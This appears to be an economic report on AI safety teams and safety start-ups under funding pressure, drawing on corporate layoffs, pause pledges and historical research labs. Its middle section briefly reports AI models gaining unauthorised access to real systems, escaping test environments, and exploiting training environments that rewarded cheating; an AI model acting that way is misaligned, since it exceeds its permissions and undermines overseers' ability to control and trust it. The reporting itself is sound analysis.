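Safety teams can lose staff to resignations as well as dismissals. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers publicly resigned from both OpenAI and Anthropic in a single week of February 2026. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left in the autumn and argued that the company fixed problems only after they appeared (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*). A company can therefore lose its most experienced safety staff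 even if its safety budget stays the same on paper.

Meta's cuts were much larger. In October 2025 it removed about 600 jobs from its AI division, while its revenue was growing by about a quarter a year. In 2026 it dismissed another 8,000 people across the company (IBTimes UK, *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'*, 2026). Meta planned a second wave in 2026 that would have cut some teams by up to 60 per cent, but cancelled it because the AI agents meant to take over the work performed worse than hoped (Stan, *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, 2026).

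In June 2026, a month after the mass layoff, Meta recruited the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that tested AI systems for weaknesses. Meta parted with them about four months later. A spokesperson said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" and cited different approaches to the work, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*. The stated reason is unrelated to cost, and Meta said it remained committed to safety research. The size of the group and its members' next jobs are unclear.

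### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more dangerous models and committed it to pause if those safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026 it weakened that commitment, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

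The company reasoned that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) also attributes the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, allowing itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

A promise to pause only when a company has a significant lead is least likely to apply when the race is closest. If three companies have models of similar quality, none has to pause, even if all three would prefer to. An agreement between them, or a law, would remove the problem. Without one, each company's promise depends on its own estimate of how far ahead it is.

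Lack of money cannot explain the change. Anthropic had raised $30 billion from investors earlier that month, and its annual revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May, according to ETV Bharat. The company was also willing to lose some business over safety. Around the same time, the Pentagon blacklisted it for refusing to let its technology be used in autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later ruled the blacklisting unlawful, Voss reports.

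Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals in place of the pledge. The goals cover the security of its models, safeguards against misuse, alignment and public policy, and Anthropic says many of them will need large company-wide efforts. They may well lead to more spending on safety than the pledge, which Anthropic never had to carry out, but they don't commit the company to stop if it misses them.

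A downturn could make Anthropic more or less likely to pause under its weaker pledge. If rivals ran out of money first, Anthropic might gain the lead that would make a pause possible. If Anthropic had to meet its computing contracts from slower sales, it could not comfortably afford a pause. The six-week training delay that Dario Amodei announced on 30 November shows that the company could still choose to slow down, at least in a month when its shares were rising.

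### Did safety staff fare worse than others?

The fairest test is to compare the share of its safety jobs that a company cut with the share of all its jobs that it cut. In most cases, at least one of these numbers is missing.

| Case | Main cause | Company's finances | Safety jobs lost | Company-wide cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, responsible innovation, September 2022 | Reorganisation as growth stopped | Profitable, revenue down 1% | Unknown, of about 24 | 13%, two months later |
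| Twitter, machine-learning ethics, November 2022 | Shortage of money | Losses and $13 billion of new debt | All but one | About 50% |
| Microsoft, ethics and society, March 2023 | Competition | $16.4 billion quarterly profit | About 7, of 30 at its peak | Just under 5% |
| Meta, responsible AI, November 2023 | Competition | $11.6 billion quarterly profit | None reported | None at the time |
| OpenAI, superalignment, May 2024 | Competition for chips, internal dispute | Revenue doubling | Leaders resigned | None reported |
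| OpenAI, AGI readiness, October 2024 | Reorganisation | $6.6 billion just raised | Leader resigned | None reported |
| OpenAI, mission alignment, early 2026 | Reorganisation | Revenue growing fast | None of 7 | None reported |
| OpenAI, Preparedness, July 2026 (closure disputed) | Reorganisation | Revenue growing fast | Apparently none | None reported |
| OpenAI, three researchers, October 2026 | Internal dispute | Revenue near $50 billion a year | 3 | None reported |
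| Meta, Virtue AI group, about October 2026 | Failed working arrangement | No sign of a shortage | Whole group, size unknown | About 10%, in May |

Whether Twitter cut safety staff more heavily than other staff depends on which teams are counted. The ethics team lost people at nearly twice the company-wide rate, while trust and safety lost people at less than a third of the company-wide rate. Musk still needed moderators to keep advertisers, but the ethics team, which published the faults in Twitter's algorithms, brought in no revenue.

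Microsoft's figures are just as ambiguous. The company dismissed seven people from a team that once had 30 members. That is 23 per cent of the team's earlier size, five times the company's general rate. But Microsoft said in May 2023 that it had 129 people working full time on responsible AI. If the seven are added to that number, the cut was about 5 per cent of full-time responsible AI staff, almost the same as the general rate.

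Meta has not published how many of the 8,000 people it dismissed in 2026 worked on safety. CafeF's account of the year's largest cuts does not include OpenAI, so it gives no company-wide rate for comparison. OpenAI's three dismissals also cannot be expressed as a percentage without a reliable count of its safety staff.

The list is also biased, because reporters notice when a company closes a team with "safety" or "alignment" in its name but rarely write about the closure of a small payments team. Without knowing how often small teams of any kind close, we cannot tell whether safety teams close more often.

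Companies have been quick to break up separate safety teams. The evidence that they dismiss safety researchers faster than other employees is much weaker, and most of the people affected moved to other teams. Counting every closure as a total loss would therefore give too high an estimate, while counting only dismissals would miss the people who moved and stopped doing safety work. For OpenAI's mission alignment team, the annual loss to safety work is between zero and roughly $4 million, the cost of seven people.

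### Staff and money added in 2026

Companies also expanded their safety and security work in 2026, partly because of accidents. The attack on Hugging Face in July led Anthropic to examine its own tests, and on 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the response. The company paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. It then built software to detect and block attempts to escape a test environment, and widened its monitoring of AI agents inside the company. These measures took staff time and delayed training, although Anthropic's pledge no longer required it to pause.

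The largest transfer of people began earlier, however. In early April, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort because it thought the firm's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The newest model had become an attractive target for thieves, and employees were using many more autonomous agents. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left model training to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work by early summer, before the incidents.

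The move was therefore a temporary precaution. If all 150 engineers had spent three months on it, it would have cost about $22 million at $600,000 per person per year. Much of the work protected Anthropic's own models and customers' data, which the company would want to do anyway. The work also took priority over research where necessary, so it may have delayed some safety studies. But the move shows how many people a growing company can shift to protective work in a few weeks when its managers think the danger is urgent.

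In the same spring, Anthropic froze changes to its main training environments for about a month after finding that some of them rewarded models for cheating. It flagged more than 10 per cent of those environments and restored them only after staff had fixed them. This was safety work because the company had found that such flaws contribute heavily to misbehaviour in its models.

Anthropic was also recruiting 32 safety and security specialists to prevent dangerous uses of its models, according to OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026). The notice, dated 16 July, two weeks before the company disclosed its incidents, covers advertised posts rather than completed hires. Even if Anthropic filled them all, they would equal 0.6 per cent of its September staff.

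Political pressure has since pushed OpenAI to give outside assessors some access. On 16 November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under a White House accord that the large AI companies had signed in September. At about the same time, California was suing OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its systems.

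Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would get the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomed it but judged that it fell short of the pledge. For example, Apollo's reports cannot use what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

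The programme is also small. Apollo will send six people for four months, or two person-years of work. Still, OpenAI announced it during the share sell-off, and neither OpenAI nor Meta blamed falling markets for the October departures at the two companies. The report that OpenAI had missed its revenue target appeared only on 3 December, so any effect on its safety budget would come later. If Apollo's team started when the agreement was announced, its four months will end in March 2027. OpenAI will then have to decide, with less revenue than it had planned for, whether to extend the programme.

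## Corporate research laboratories in earlier technology downturns

Among the companies that closed or broke up safety teams, only Twitter was clearly short of money, so those closures are poor evidence of what would happen if an AI company's sales collapsed. Older corporate laboratories, which did long-term research funded by a business that sold something else, are better evidence. IBM Research and Bell Labs shrank sharply between 1992 and 2002, Xerox separated from its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), and Interval Research closed.

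### Why companies pay for research that helps their rivals

A company keeps only part of the value of its research, because rivals can read the papers, hire the scientists and use findings that no patent protects. PARC's researchers invented the graphical user interface, for example, but Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from it.

*The decline of science in corporate R&D*, by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, explains why companies invest in research anyway. Researchers occasionally invent a product as valuable as nylon. More often they steer engineers towards promising ideas, or recognise a useful outside invention and help the company adapt it. Letting researchers publish attracts good scientists, and a respected laboratory impresses investors and customers. A monopoly can also pass the cost on to its customers. AT&T, which owned Bell Labs and ran America's national telephone system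 until 1984, could add what MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* calls a "research tax" to every call.

Budgets for long-term research are easy to cut because the savings come at once, while the loss comes years later and falls partly on other people. A company that lays off the engineers working on next year's product will have nothing new to sell next year, but few customers notice if it lays off its physicists. Managers are tempted to make these cuts in good years too, so a laboratory that shrinks in a slump may have been in decline for a long time.

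### IBM Research in the early 1990s

IBM's crisis had more to do with its own strategy than with a fall in demand for computers. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM Will Slash 25,000 Jobs in Restructuring* reported in December 1992 that customers were finding alternatives to IBM's large mainframes, while its sales of personal computers soared after a price cut.

IBM cut its total staff by about 20 per cent in 1992 and 1993. Its research division had already shrunk from about 3,200 people to 3,000 as staff left, and managers planned to cut another 12 per cent, according to Physics Today's *IBM Cuts Research in Physical Sciences at Yorktown Heights and Almaden* (1993). That would leave about 2,640, a slightly smaller percentage loss than the whole company's. The number of physicists would fall by about a third, from about 330 to perhaps 220. James McGroddy, who oversaw research, limited work unrelated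 to IBM's products to 3 per cent of research spending.

McGroddy cut the budget of IBM's research division by 22 per cent over two years, according to MIT Technology Review's *Into the Big Blue Yonder*, while IBM cut its total research and development budget of $5.1 billion by nearly $2 billion, or almost 40 per cent. The division therefore suffered less than the engineering departments. McGroddy was also a good advocate for it. When Louis Gerstner became chief executive in April 1993 and asked each senior manager to describe his operation, McGroddy had a report on the division's contributions ready. Gerstner later admitted that he had considered breaking the division up.

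By 1999 the division was back to about 3,000 staff and had a bigger budget than before the crisis, but it did less basic science. Cherry Murray, who ran physical sciences at rival Bell Labs, said in a talk that IBM had lost half its physics researchers and that what it once had was gone.

The shift away from physics would probably have happened without the crisis. Bell Labs was moving from physics and materials to software in the same years, although its parent, AT&T, was prospering. IBM's losses made the change faster and deeper, and made it harder for physicists to find work elsewhere. IBM had hired almost none for several years, and the senior people who left were competing with younger scientists for a few university posts.

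### Bell Labs after 2000

AT&T split off its equipment business as Lucent in 1996, and most of Bell Labs went with it. Lucent's shares began to fall sharply in early 2000, and telephone companies that were short of cash stopped buying much of its most advanced equipment. In its 2002 financial year, Lucent lost $11.9 billion and cut research and development spending by 34 per cent to $2.3 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Bell Labs struggles to regain its glory*. Because revenue fell faster, research and development still rose from 16 to 19 per cent of revenue.

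These figures imply that revenue fell 44 per cent, from about $22 billion to $12 billion, and that the pass-through was roughly 0.8. The estimate is rough because Lucent was also selling and spinning off businesses, which took revenue and research with them. The estimate also covers all research and development, most of which was product engineering.

According to the Associated Press report, core long-term research alone went from 1,000 people in 1999 to 500 in late 2002. Lucent as a whole shrank from 155,000 staff to about 45,000 in two years, though GlobeSt's *More Lucent Job Cuts Will Impact NJ Market* (2002) attributes many of those reductions to businesses Lucent had shed. Long-term researchers do not seem to have fared worse than other staff.

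Physics at Bell Labs had been shrinking since long before the crash. The physical sciences group had 300 to 400 people in the late 1970s, about 110 a few years before the crash and about 60 in October 2001, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (2001). If the counts are comparable, about five-sixths of the decline came before the crash. The main cause was the break-up of AT&T's monopoly in 1984, after which the company had to pay for research out of sales in competitive markets.

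Even the last 50 departures were not all due to the slump. In July 2000 Lucent announced that it would spin off its chip business as Agere Systems, so that Agere could sell more freely to Lucent's competitors. Philip Platzman, a theorist who had worked at Bell Labs for 41 years, said a third of the physics group left with Agere. But Agere laid off about a third of its own workforce in the slump, including many of the 275 former Bell Labs scientists who worked on silicon and optical components.

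Unlike IBM Research, Bell Labs did not recover. After the French company Alcatel bought its parent, Lucent, in late 2006, a Bell Labs research director told Physics Today that "Research scales with revenue" and hoped that a larger parent would mean more research (*Bell Labs parent merges into communications giant*, 2007). But the merged company disbanded the materials science group in 2008, and only a few scientists remained in the laboratory's traditional field of semiconductor physics (Feder, *The bell tolls for Bell Labs*, 2008). The laboratory still had 850 research staff, about a fifth of them doing work that managers described as undirected, but its physicists now worked mostly on networks, wireless and optics.

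### PARC and Interval Research

Xerox was in trouble because of its copier business. It had lost its monopoly on the technology, which let in Japanese competitors (Knowledge at Wharton). By the time a rating agency cut its debt to junk status, it also had serious problems collecting bills, according to Hechinger's *Xerox's Debt Is Downgraded, Renewing Pressure to Sell Assets*. PARC cost $70 million a year and was the only one of Xerox's seven laboratories assigned to explore technologies unrelated to current products.

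In December 2001 Xerox cut 40 of PARC's 265 posts and announced that the laboratory would become a separate company in January (Los Angeles Times, *Xerox to Spin Off Research Center*). Xerox had spent 14 months talking to more than 40 possible partners without reaching a firm agreement. The wider downturn probably mattered most in this search, because Xerox needed to share the cost of PARC just when other companies were cutting back. Jack Goldman, who had founded the laboratory, doubted that they would invest "in this climate". PARC therefore started as a separate company wholly owned by Xerox (CNN Money, 2001). Xerox executives later described it as a business that served outside clients (ABC News, *Xerox's Research Arm Now a Business, Execs Say*).

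Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft, set up Interval Research in 1992 without a parent company and promised ten years of funding for 100 researchers. He closed it on 21 April 2000, six weeks after the Nasdaq's peak, after spending about $100 million. The decision was under way before the crash. In 1999 Tech Monitor relayed a report that the laboratory was moving to projects related to cable television, Allen's new interest, and that its director had stepped down.

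In 1998 and 1999, Allen had agreed to buy four cable companies for a total of $14 billion, about 140 times what he spent on Interval in total. He could easily have paid for the last two years. The head of his investment company said it no longer made sense to fund research "with a long lead time", according to CIOL's *Allen shuts down research firm*.

Reports disagree on how many people lost their jobs when Interval closed. CIOL says Allen dismissed 90 of 120 staff and moved the other 30 to a new cable venture, but Markoff (*A Silicon Valley Laboratory Shuts Down*, 2000) counted only 50 remaining employees, 30 of whom would receive job offers. Markoff's figure fits better with the staff of about 70 that Tech Monitor reported a year earlier. If Markoff is right, Interval was already down to about half its planned size before the closure.

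### Whether companies cut research in recessions

The decline of corporate science extended far beyond these laboratories. Arora and his co-authors matched scientific articles to 4,068 listed American companies with at least one patent, and found 452,297 articles with a company author between 1980 and 2006. Companies did less science over the period. Much of the fall came from new companies that published little or nothing, but companies with established research programmes also cut back markedly, especially on high-quality papers. Investors and acquirers came to value a company's scientific work less, but valued its patents as much as before.

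Companies might have published less because they became more secretive, not because they did less research. Arora and his co-authors think this unlikely to be the main cause, though they cannot rule it out. Survey data from America's National Science Foundation, which do not depend on publication, also show a decline in research, from 28 per cent of corporate research and development in 1985 to 21 per cent in 2009. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, linked the decline to globalisation and to companies' focus on fewer lines of business. Both trends continued through booms and recessions.

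Economic theory suggests that a recession should make research relatively more attractive. Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2008), in *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment*, set out a simple model in which equipment pays off this year and research pays off next year. Suppose that demand is 120 in a good year and 80 in a bad one, and that each year has a three-in-four chance of being like the one before. A company that can borrow freely buys equipment in proportion to this year's demand, so it spends a third less in a bad year. It sets its research spending in proportion to the demand it expects next year:

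- after a good year: 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 80 = 110
- after a bad year: 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 120 = 90

Research therefore falls by only 18 per cent, and its share of investment rises. A company with limited credit cannot do this, because it can spend no more on research than a fixed multiple of its current profit, so research has to fall when profit does.

To test the model, Aghion and his co-authors followed about 13,000 French firms from 1993 to 2004. French banks must report any firm that fails to pay a supplier, and other banks then lend that firm less, so the economists treated a missed payment in the previous year as a sign of limited credit. About 7 per cent of firms had one in any given year. Among firms without credit problems, the share of investment that went to research rose in bad years. Among firms with credit problems, it fell sharply in bad years and did not rise as much in good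 ones, so a series of booms and slumps left them doing less research on average. The results held for firms that were still in the data four years after a missed payment, so dying firms are unlikely to explain them.

In the published version, *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (2012), Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues add that the pattern appeared only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or own few physical assets. Independent AI companies fit that description fairly well, since they raise large sums from investors and rent much of their computing. The match is otherwise poor, because the median French firm in the study had about 30 employees and the study measured only the research spending that firms recorded as an investment, which swings more than researchers' wages.

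The evidence is also mixed on timing. An American study by Barlevy (2007) found no sign that a company's current cash flow affects how its research spending responds to the business cycle. Aghion and his co-authors point out that the previous year's cash flow did matter in Barlevy's estimates, which suggests the effect is delayed.

Anthropic and OpenAI still had large reserves in the autumn of 2026, so they were not yet short of credit. The French results suggest that they would protect long-term work in a short slump. If a long slump used up their reserves and investors refused to replenish them, they would become more like the credit-constrained firms.

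### How far the comparison holds for AI safety teams

Safety researchers at AI companies, like the physicists at Bell Labs, depend on money that other people earn or raise. Much of the benefit of their work also goes to people outside the company. A published method for detecting deception in a model helps every company that reads the paper, and if it prevents a disaster, it also helps people who never bought the model. The company that employs the researchers has reason to pay only for its own share of that benefit. It may also decide, as many large American companies did with science, to rely on universities and start-ups for the research and pay only to apply it.

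AI companies need some safety work to sell their products. Business customers won't trust a model that leaks their data or follows an attacker's instructions, and some laws require safety measures. As its revenue collapsed, Lucent kept spending heavily on product development because it needed something to sell when its customers recovered. An AI company has the same reason to keep its safeguards working.

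Safety work is also a very small part of what an AI company spends. The mid-range guess for Anthropic's safety work, $590 million a year, equals about five days of the company's operating costs at the January to September 2026 rate. Cutting all of it would do little to solve a serious financial problem, but that gives safety work only limited protection. Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team in 2023 even though doing so saved next to nothing.

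Lucent also lost nearly half its revenue in a year, a far worse shock than OpenAI or Anthropic had faced by early December 2026.

The comparison fits some kinds of safety work much better than others. Research on how to control systems far more capable than today's is closest to physics at Bell Labs, because its benefits are distant and widely shared. It would probably shrink in good years too, and faster in a slump. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, is more like IBM's semiconductor research. A company can use it to find faults in its products, so the teams may survive a crisis. But managers would push them to work on faults that customers notice.

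Pre-release testing and safeguards against misuse resemble Lucent's product development. Spending on them would fall if a company released fewer models, but probably by a smaller percentage than the company's revenue, as Lucent's spending did. A safety team spun off as an independent organisation would, like PARC, have to find clients while many of them were cutting costs.

Interval is the best precedent for safety work that rests on one leader's promise, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its superalignment team. Allen ended his support two years earlier than he had promised, while he was spending billions on cable companies, so research funded by such a pledge depends on the leader's priorities as well as the share price.

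## Safety companies that depend on investors

Interval Research depended on one rich man and closed when his interests changed. Start-ups that do AI safety research usually have several investors, but most of these companies lose money and must keep selling shares to those investors or new ones.

### What the companies do

Goodfire works on interpretability and sells tools for examining and altering models. Its investor Work-Bench says Goodfire is expanding partnerships with makers of AI agents and life sciences organisations. Irregular runs unreleased models in simulated environments to see whether they can carry out cyberattacks, and helps build defences. Gray Swan runs contests in which thousands of security experts try to make models misbehave. It uses the results to train an automated attacker and a filter that blocks harmful requests, and sells both to businesses.

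Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, meaning they pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. In January 2026, it changed from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its product, Watcher, lets customers monitor and control their AI agents, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026).

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has no product. It aims to build a powerful and safe AI directly.

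Most of the sums below come from the companies themselves: Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* and *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Irregular (2025), Apollo Research (2026) and Gray Swan (2026). The valuations of Irregular and Gray Swan are less certain. Irregular's comes from an unnamed source in Brandom's *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (2025), and Gray Swan's comes from Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* described Irregular's talks about a new round.

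| Company | Date | Sum | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | 2025 | $50 million | Not published | Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, Anthropic |
| Irregular | September 2025 | $80 million | $450 million | Sequoia, Redpoint |
| Apollo Research | January 2026 | Not published | Not published | 50Y, Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic |
| Goodfire | February 2026 | $150 million | $1.25 billion | B Capital, Salesforce, Eric Schmidt |
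| Gray Swan | May 2026 | $40 million | $200 million | Wing, Madrona |
| Safe Superintelligence | July 2026 | Reportedly $5 billion | Not published | Nvidia |
| Irregular | In talks, September 2026 | Not final | $1.5 billion | Thrive Capital, Greenoaks |

Nvidia did not disclose what it paid for its stake in Safe Superintelligence. Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture* cites a Bloomberg figure of $5 billion. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company had raised $7 billion since its founding. These figures are inconsistent, because the company had already raised more than $3 billion before Nvidia invested, and another $5 billion would bring the total above $8 billion.

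Even $5 billion is about 15 times what Goodfire, Irregular and Gray Swan have raised combined. An estimate of investor funding for AI safety therefore depends almost entirely on whether it includes Safe Superintelligence. Since the company plans to spend heavily on training its own models, it is more like a frontier company than a firm that tests models.

### How long the money lasts

A start-up raises money in rounds, selling new shares each time. The price of those shares sets the valuation of the whole company until the next round, even if conditions change. Investors usually provide enough money to last 18 months to two years and expect the company to have grown by then.

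A safety company with $30 million in the bank that spends $1.5 million a month and earns $0.3 million would lose $1.2 million a month, so its runway would be 25 months.

| Case | Monthly spending | Monthly revenue | Monthly loss | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1.5 million | $0.3 million | $1.2 million | 25 months |
| Revenue halves | $1.5 million | $0.15 million | $1.35 million | 22 months |
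| Revenue halves, spending falls by a third at once | $1 million | $0.15 million | $0.85 million | 35 months |
| Revenue halves, spending falls by a third after a year | $1.5 million, then $1 million | $0.15 million | $1.35 million, then $0.85 million | 28 months |

Losing half its customer revenue shortens this company's runway by less than three months, because customers were paying only a fifth of its bills. Its survival depends far more on the next funding round and on how soon its managers cut costs. They also can't wait until the money runs out, because finding investors can take six months and closing a company properly requires money for redundancy pay and leases. With 22 months left, they have to decide within about a year whether a new round is likely.

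Irregular seems to be under less pressure. Its roughly 50 employees would cost $30 million a year at the $600,000 per person used earlier for frontier companies. The $80 million it raised in 2025 would cover more than two and a half years of that cost, and the company was already earning millions of dollars a year. Computing costs could shorten that time considerably, but a delay of a few months in its new funding round should not endanger it.

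A lower valuation can hurt a company even if investors are still willing to fund it. If Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation includes the $150 million it raised, the new investors bought 12 per cent of the company. At a quarter of that valuation, the existing owners would have had to give up 48 per cent to raise the same sum. Venture investors also usually have the right to get their money back first if a company is sold. Goodfire has raised $209 million in total, so on those terms a sale for less than that would leave nothing for founders and staff with ordinary shares, who would have good reason to leave beforehand.

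### When customers and investors fail together

Irregular's clients are Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to Globes. Gray Swan has over 20 customers, and Forbes names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance among them. Neither company says what share of its revenue comes from AI companies.

The investors include the same companies and their backers. Anthropic owns part of Goodfire. Menlo Ventures, which led Goodfire's 2025 round, also runs a fund with Anthropic, and Goldman (2026) reports that this fund invested in RunSybil, a start-up whose AI agents look for weaknesses in companies' software. Menlo and Lightspeed raised extra money from their own backers to buy more of Anthropic before it listed, according to Newcomer's *Anthropic’s Pending IPO Has Silicon Valley on the Edge of Its Seat*. Safe Superintelligence will use part of Nvidia's investment to get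 access to Nvidia's newest computers, which makes Nvidia its supplier as well as its investor.

Suppose a safety start-up has a one-in-five chance each year of seeing its sales to AI companies halve and a one-in-five chance of failing to raise money. If the two were unrelated, both would happen about one year in 25. If the same slump causes both, they could happen together as often as one year in five.

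The overlap can also help safety companies. On 4 December, Anthropic's shares closed 52 per cent above their offer price, so Menlo and Lightspeed have large gains on paper. Newcomer reported in late October that many institutions that invest in venture funds had received little cash back in the past decade and so could not keep backing ever larger funds. Once Anthropic's early investors can sell their shares, some of the proceeds could go back into start-ups, including safety companies.

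### When no new round comes

Managers who cannot raise money usually cut staff first, starting with those whose work brings in no revenue. At Gray Swan, that work could include the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which it launched on 1 December to compare AI models on 17 safety benchmarks. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public tests itself, separately from its private work for AI companies, and lets anyone use the results. Gray Swan has a reason to keep the tracker because it also advertises the company. If Gray Swan dropped it, AI companies could still buy private tests, but the public would lose the comparison.

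A company can also sell itself. In 2024 Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, which tested AI models for weaknesses, and in 2025 the security company Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, which protects AI applications from attack. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications (Bloomberg Government, *Google Partner Tenex Raises $250 Million for AI Security Tools*, 2026). These buyers were competing for companies during a boom. By late October 2026 high interest rates had already hurt the market for acquisitions, according to Newcomer, so a company forced to sell now would probably get a much lower price.

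A sale can also end a tester's independence. OpenAI's rivals are unlikely to show their unreleased models to a company OpenAI owns, and the public has less reason to trust that company's assessments of OpenAI. The staff may also leave. Meta's arrangement with the team from Virtue AI lasted four months.

Some safety companies have changed course instead, though none of the recent examples was short of investors. Goodfire's 2025 round was meant to pay for Ember, a platform for interpreting models. By February 2026 the company was working on retraining models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Torrence's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*. Understanding a model well enough to retrain it could make the model both safer and a better product. In a slump, Goodfire would have to put more of its effort into whichever use customers paid for.

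Apollo Research and a smaller group, Luthien, moved from charity towards business. Luthien became a public benefit corporation because grants were too slow for the market it wanted to influence, and because the start-up programme it had joined accepts only for-profit companies. Apollo said it could not easily meet growing demand as a nonprofit. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at an outside firm's valuation, and has reserved board seats for directors who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Donors still fund part of its research and governance. If investors lost interest, Apollo could ask donors to fund more, but they might hesitate to subsidise a company whose shareholders would benefit.

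### Earlier droughts in venture funding

American venture investment fell by about 80 per cent in three years, from about $105 billion in 2000 to $41 billion in 2001, $22 billion in 2002 and just under $20 billion in 2003, according to the industry's MoneyTree survey. It did not pass its 2000 level again until 2018, even without adjusting for inflation. A start-up that raised enough money in March 2000 to last two years had to look for more in early 2002, when investors were spending about a fifth as much.

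The next big fall in venture investment was shallower. The data company Crunchbase counted about $680 billion worldwide in 2021, $445 billion in 2022 and $285 billion in 2023, a drop of 58 per cent in two years. The total then rose slightly in 2024. In 2022, large rounds for older companies shrank much more than first rounds, which suggests that a company like Goodfire, which has already raised $209 million, would have more trouble raising money in a downturn than a newly founded one.

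Most AI companies escaped that second drought, and the decline in funding was mostly in other industries. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by 2024 AI companies were receiving about a third of all venture money. An AI market downturn would more closely resemble the one after 2000, when investors turned against the industry the start-ups sold to.

In the example above, the company whose revenue halved had 22 months of runway, or 35 if it cut spending at once. It would have run out of money in the middle of the funding drought after 2000, or close to the end of the drought if it had cut its budget by a third.

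### Rounds since October 2026

Investors have continued to fund companies in neighbouring fields during the sell-off. Rein Security, which protects companies' AI agents, raised $25 million in October (The Paypers, *Rein Security secures USD 25 mln Series A*). Plurai, which tests agents in simulated workplaces, announced funding of $13 million on 11 November (Jolyen, 2026, *Plurai Raises $13 Million to Improve AI Agent Reliability Through Simulations*). On 3 December, the security company Aikido announced funding of $370 million, Method Security $140 million, and Pangram, which detects AI-written text, $50 million (PYMNTS, 2026, *Aikido Raises $370 Million for AI-Powered Security*). Aikido's valuation had quadrupled since January.

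Investors probably committed some of this money before the worst of the slide, because companies often announce a round weeks or months after agreeing it. Companies rarely announce failed attempts to raise money. Irregular's round was still unfinished on 23 September, two weeks before the Nasdaq's peak, and the company does not appear to have announced its completion by 4 December. Investors may have become cautious, or the company may have chosen not to publicise the deal.

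The larger rounds also went to cybersecurity, which overlaps only partly with AI safety research. Investors were enthusiastic about cybersecurity before the sell-off. The AI monitoring company HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September (Arghire, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, 2026), and Armadin, whose AI agents imitate hackers, raised $255.5 million on 1 October (Reuters, *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn*, 2026).

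The clearest case of a safety donor investing during the slide was much smaller. On 25 November Sequent, a London start-up that searches for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules, announced $2.2 million from investors including Metaplanet, Jaan Tallinn's investment firm (Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic.

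### Partial protections

Investors who care about safety as well as profit may keep funding a company after others have stopped. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that also makes grants, invested in Apollo. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new safety organisations, offers for-profit companies up to $5 million and "sometimes much more", according to Manifund. Halcyon says the 30 organisations it helped launch have since raised $500 million from others. Coefficient Giving also invests in AI and biosecurity companies, and by default gives the shares to charity. It expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

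Five million dollars would keep the example company going for less than four months after its revenue halved. Halcyon could not rescue many companies of that size at once, though Coefficient could rescue several. Much of the available help is also for people starting something new. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, makes seed grants of up to $200,000 and accepts some for-profit companies, but a grant of that size would do little for a company spending $1.5 million a month.

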